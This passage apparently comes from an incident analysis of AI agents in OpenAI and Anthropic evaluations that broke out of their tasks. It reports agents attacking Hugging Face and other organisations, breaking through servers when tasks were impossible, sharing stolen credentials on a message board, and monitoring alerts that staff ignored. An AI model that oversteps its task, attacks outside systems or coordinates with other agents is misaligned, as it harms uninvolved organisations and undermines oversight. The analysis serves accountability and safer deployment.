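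OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of finding the connection, but did not tell Australia until 84 days after the breach. OpenAI may have taken weeks to discover the breach, which would be a failure of monitoring, or discovered it early and taken weeks to report it, which would be a failure of management. To determine which happened, an inquiry would need the date on which someone at OpenAI first knew of the breach.

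In this table, a dash marks a point that the dates alone cannot settle.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents | Medicare portal | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Setting** | Evaluation, after similar behaviour in training | Evaluation | Training or evaluation | Training or evaluation |
| **Who noticed first** | Hugging Face | Anthropic, for at least two of the three victims | — | — |
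| **Developer's time to detection** | 8 days to an alert, 9 to the link with Hugging Face | At least 84 days for the earliest | — | — |
| **Time to notification** | 9 days | At least 91 days from the earliest to the public post | 84 days | About four months to confirmation |
| **What stopped it** | Many runs ended for unknown reasons, then Hugging Face cut access | Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity evaluations, long after the earliest breach | — | — |
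| **Cause given** | Impossible tasks, persistence, messages between agents | An internet connection that should not have existed | — | — |
| **Who checked it** | METR and Redwood for the agents' behaviour, and CrowdStrike for key findings | Anthropic | — | — |

CrowdStrike, a security company, worked for OpenAI and its lawyers, so its check was less independent than METR's.

### The five questions

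| Question | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| **How many runs, and whom did they affect?** | Mostly answered: about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and some also used accounts and systems belonging to others | Answered, if the search found everything: six runs and three organisations |
| **Why did the behaviour arise?** | Partly answered: the training explanation is plausible but untested | Partly answered: Claude took real systems for part of the test |
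| **Why did the checks miss it?** | Mostly answered: staff did not act on alerts, and OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on coding work inside the company | Partly answered: neither company knew about the internet connection |
| **Which decisions allowed it?** | Unanswered: the reasons for continuing in June and restarting in July | Unanswered: a misunderstanding does not identify who should have tested the connection |
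| **Does the fix cover the class?** | Unanswered: no outsider has tested the new controls | Unanswered: the UK test went wrong with authorised internet access |

The count of three companies partly answers the first question for Google. The known dates do not resolve anything else about Google or the Medicare portal.

OpenAI's plan addresses the mistake of 27 June. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was correct, so under this rule staff should have paused the test. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew the signs of that break-in when it made this claim. A staged incident with unfamiliar signs, preferably designed by outsiders, would test the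 monitoring better.

### How far the lessons apply to customers' systems

OpenAI argues that its products would have behaved very differently. In preliminary tests, adding the harness and standing instructions that it uses in production reduced agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task by up to a factor of 100. OpenAI also had a second model review records from the incident, and says that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. One of its products can run this kind of review before risky tool calls.

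Nobody outside OpenAI has checked these figures. The report also attributes the hundredfold drop to ChatGPT's setup in one passage and to the setup of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. Even if the figure is right, the risk to a victim may not fall by the same factor, because one agent can give many others access. In July, a single agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them where hundreds of other agents could use them.

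Other differences are harder to dispute. In the tests, tens of thousands of agents ran at once and shared a server, and some had large enough budgets to work for days. OpenAI found that agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. The retailer's refund agent finishes a request in eleven recorded steps, usually has a solvable task, and shares no workspace with other agents. The rates of misbehaviour in these tests are therefore almost useless for estimating how often the refund agent would overstep. They are more relevant to a company that leaves many coding agents running overnight with one shared login.

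Impossible tasks also occur in ordinary work. In the first case that OpenAI describes in detail, from a training run on 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from files it could not open, and it tried to break through the server to get them. An office worker could easily give an agent the same task by forgetting to share a folder. A deployer can prepare by giving the agent an approved way to report that it cannot finish, and by testing it with tasks that have no solution.

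The mistakes in the human response didn't depend on the model or on which safeguards were off. Staff traced an alert correctly but let the activity continue, engineers closed one route and restarted the system, and two companies each assumed that a connection was closed. The retailer could make almost the same three mistakes with its refund agent. It can check for the last one by trying to reach an outside website from its own test system.
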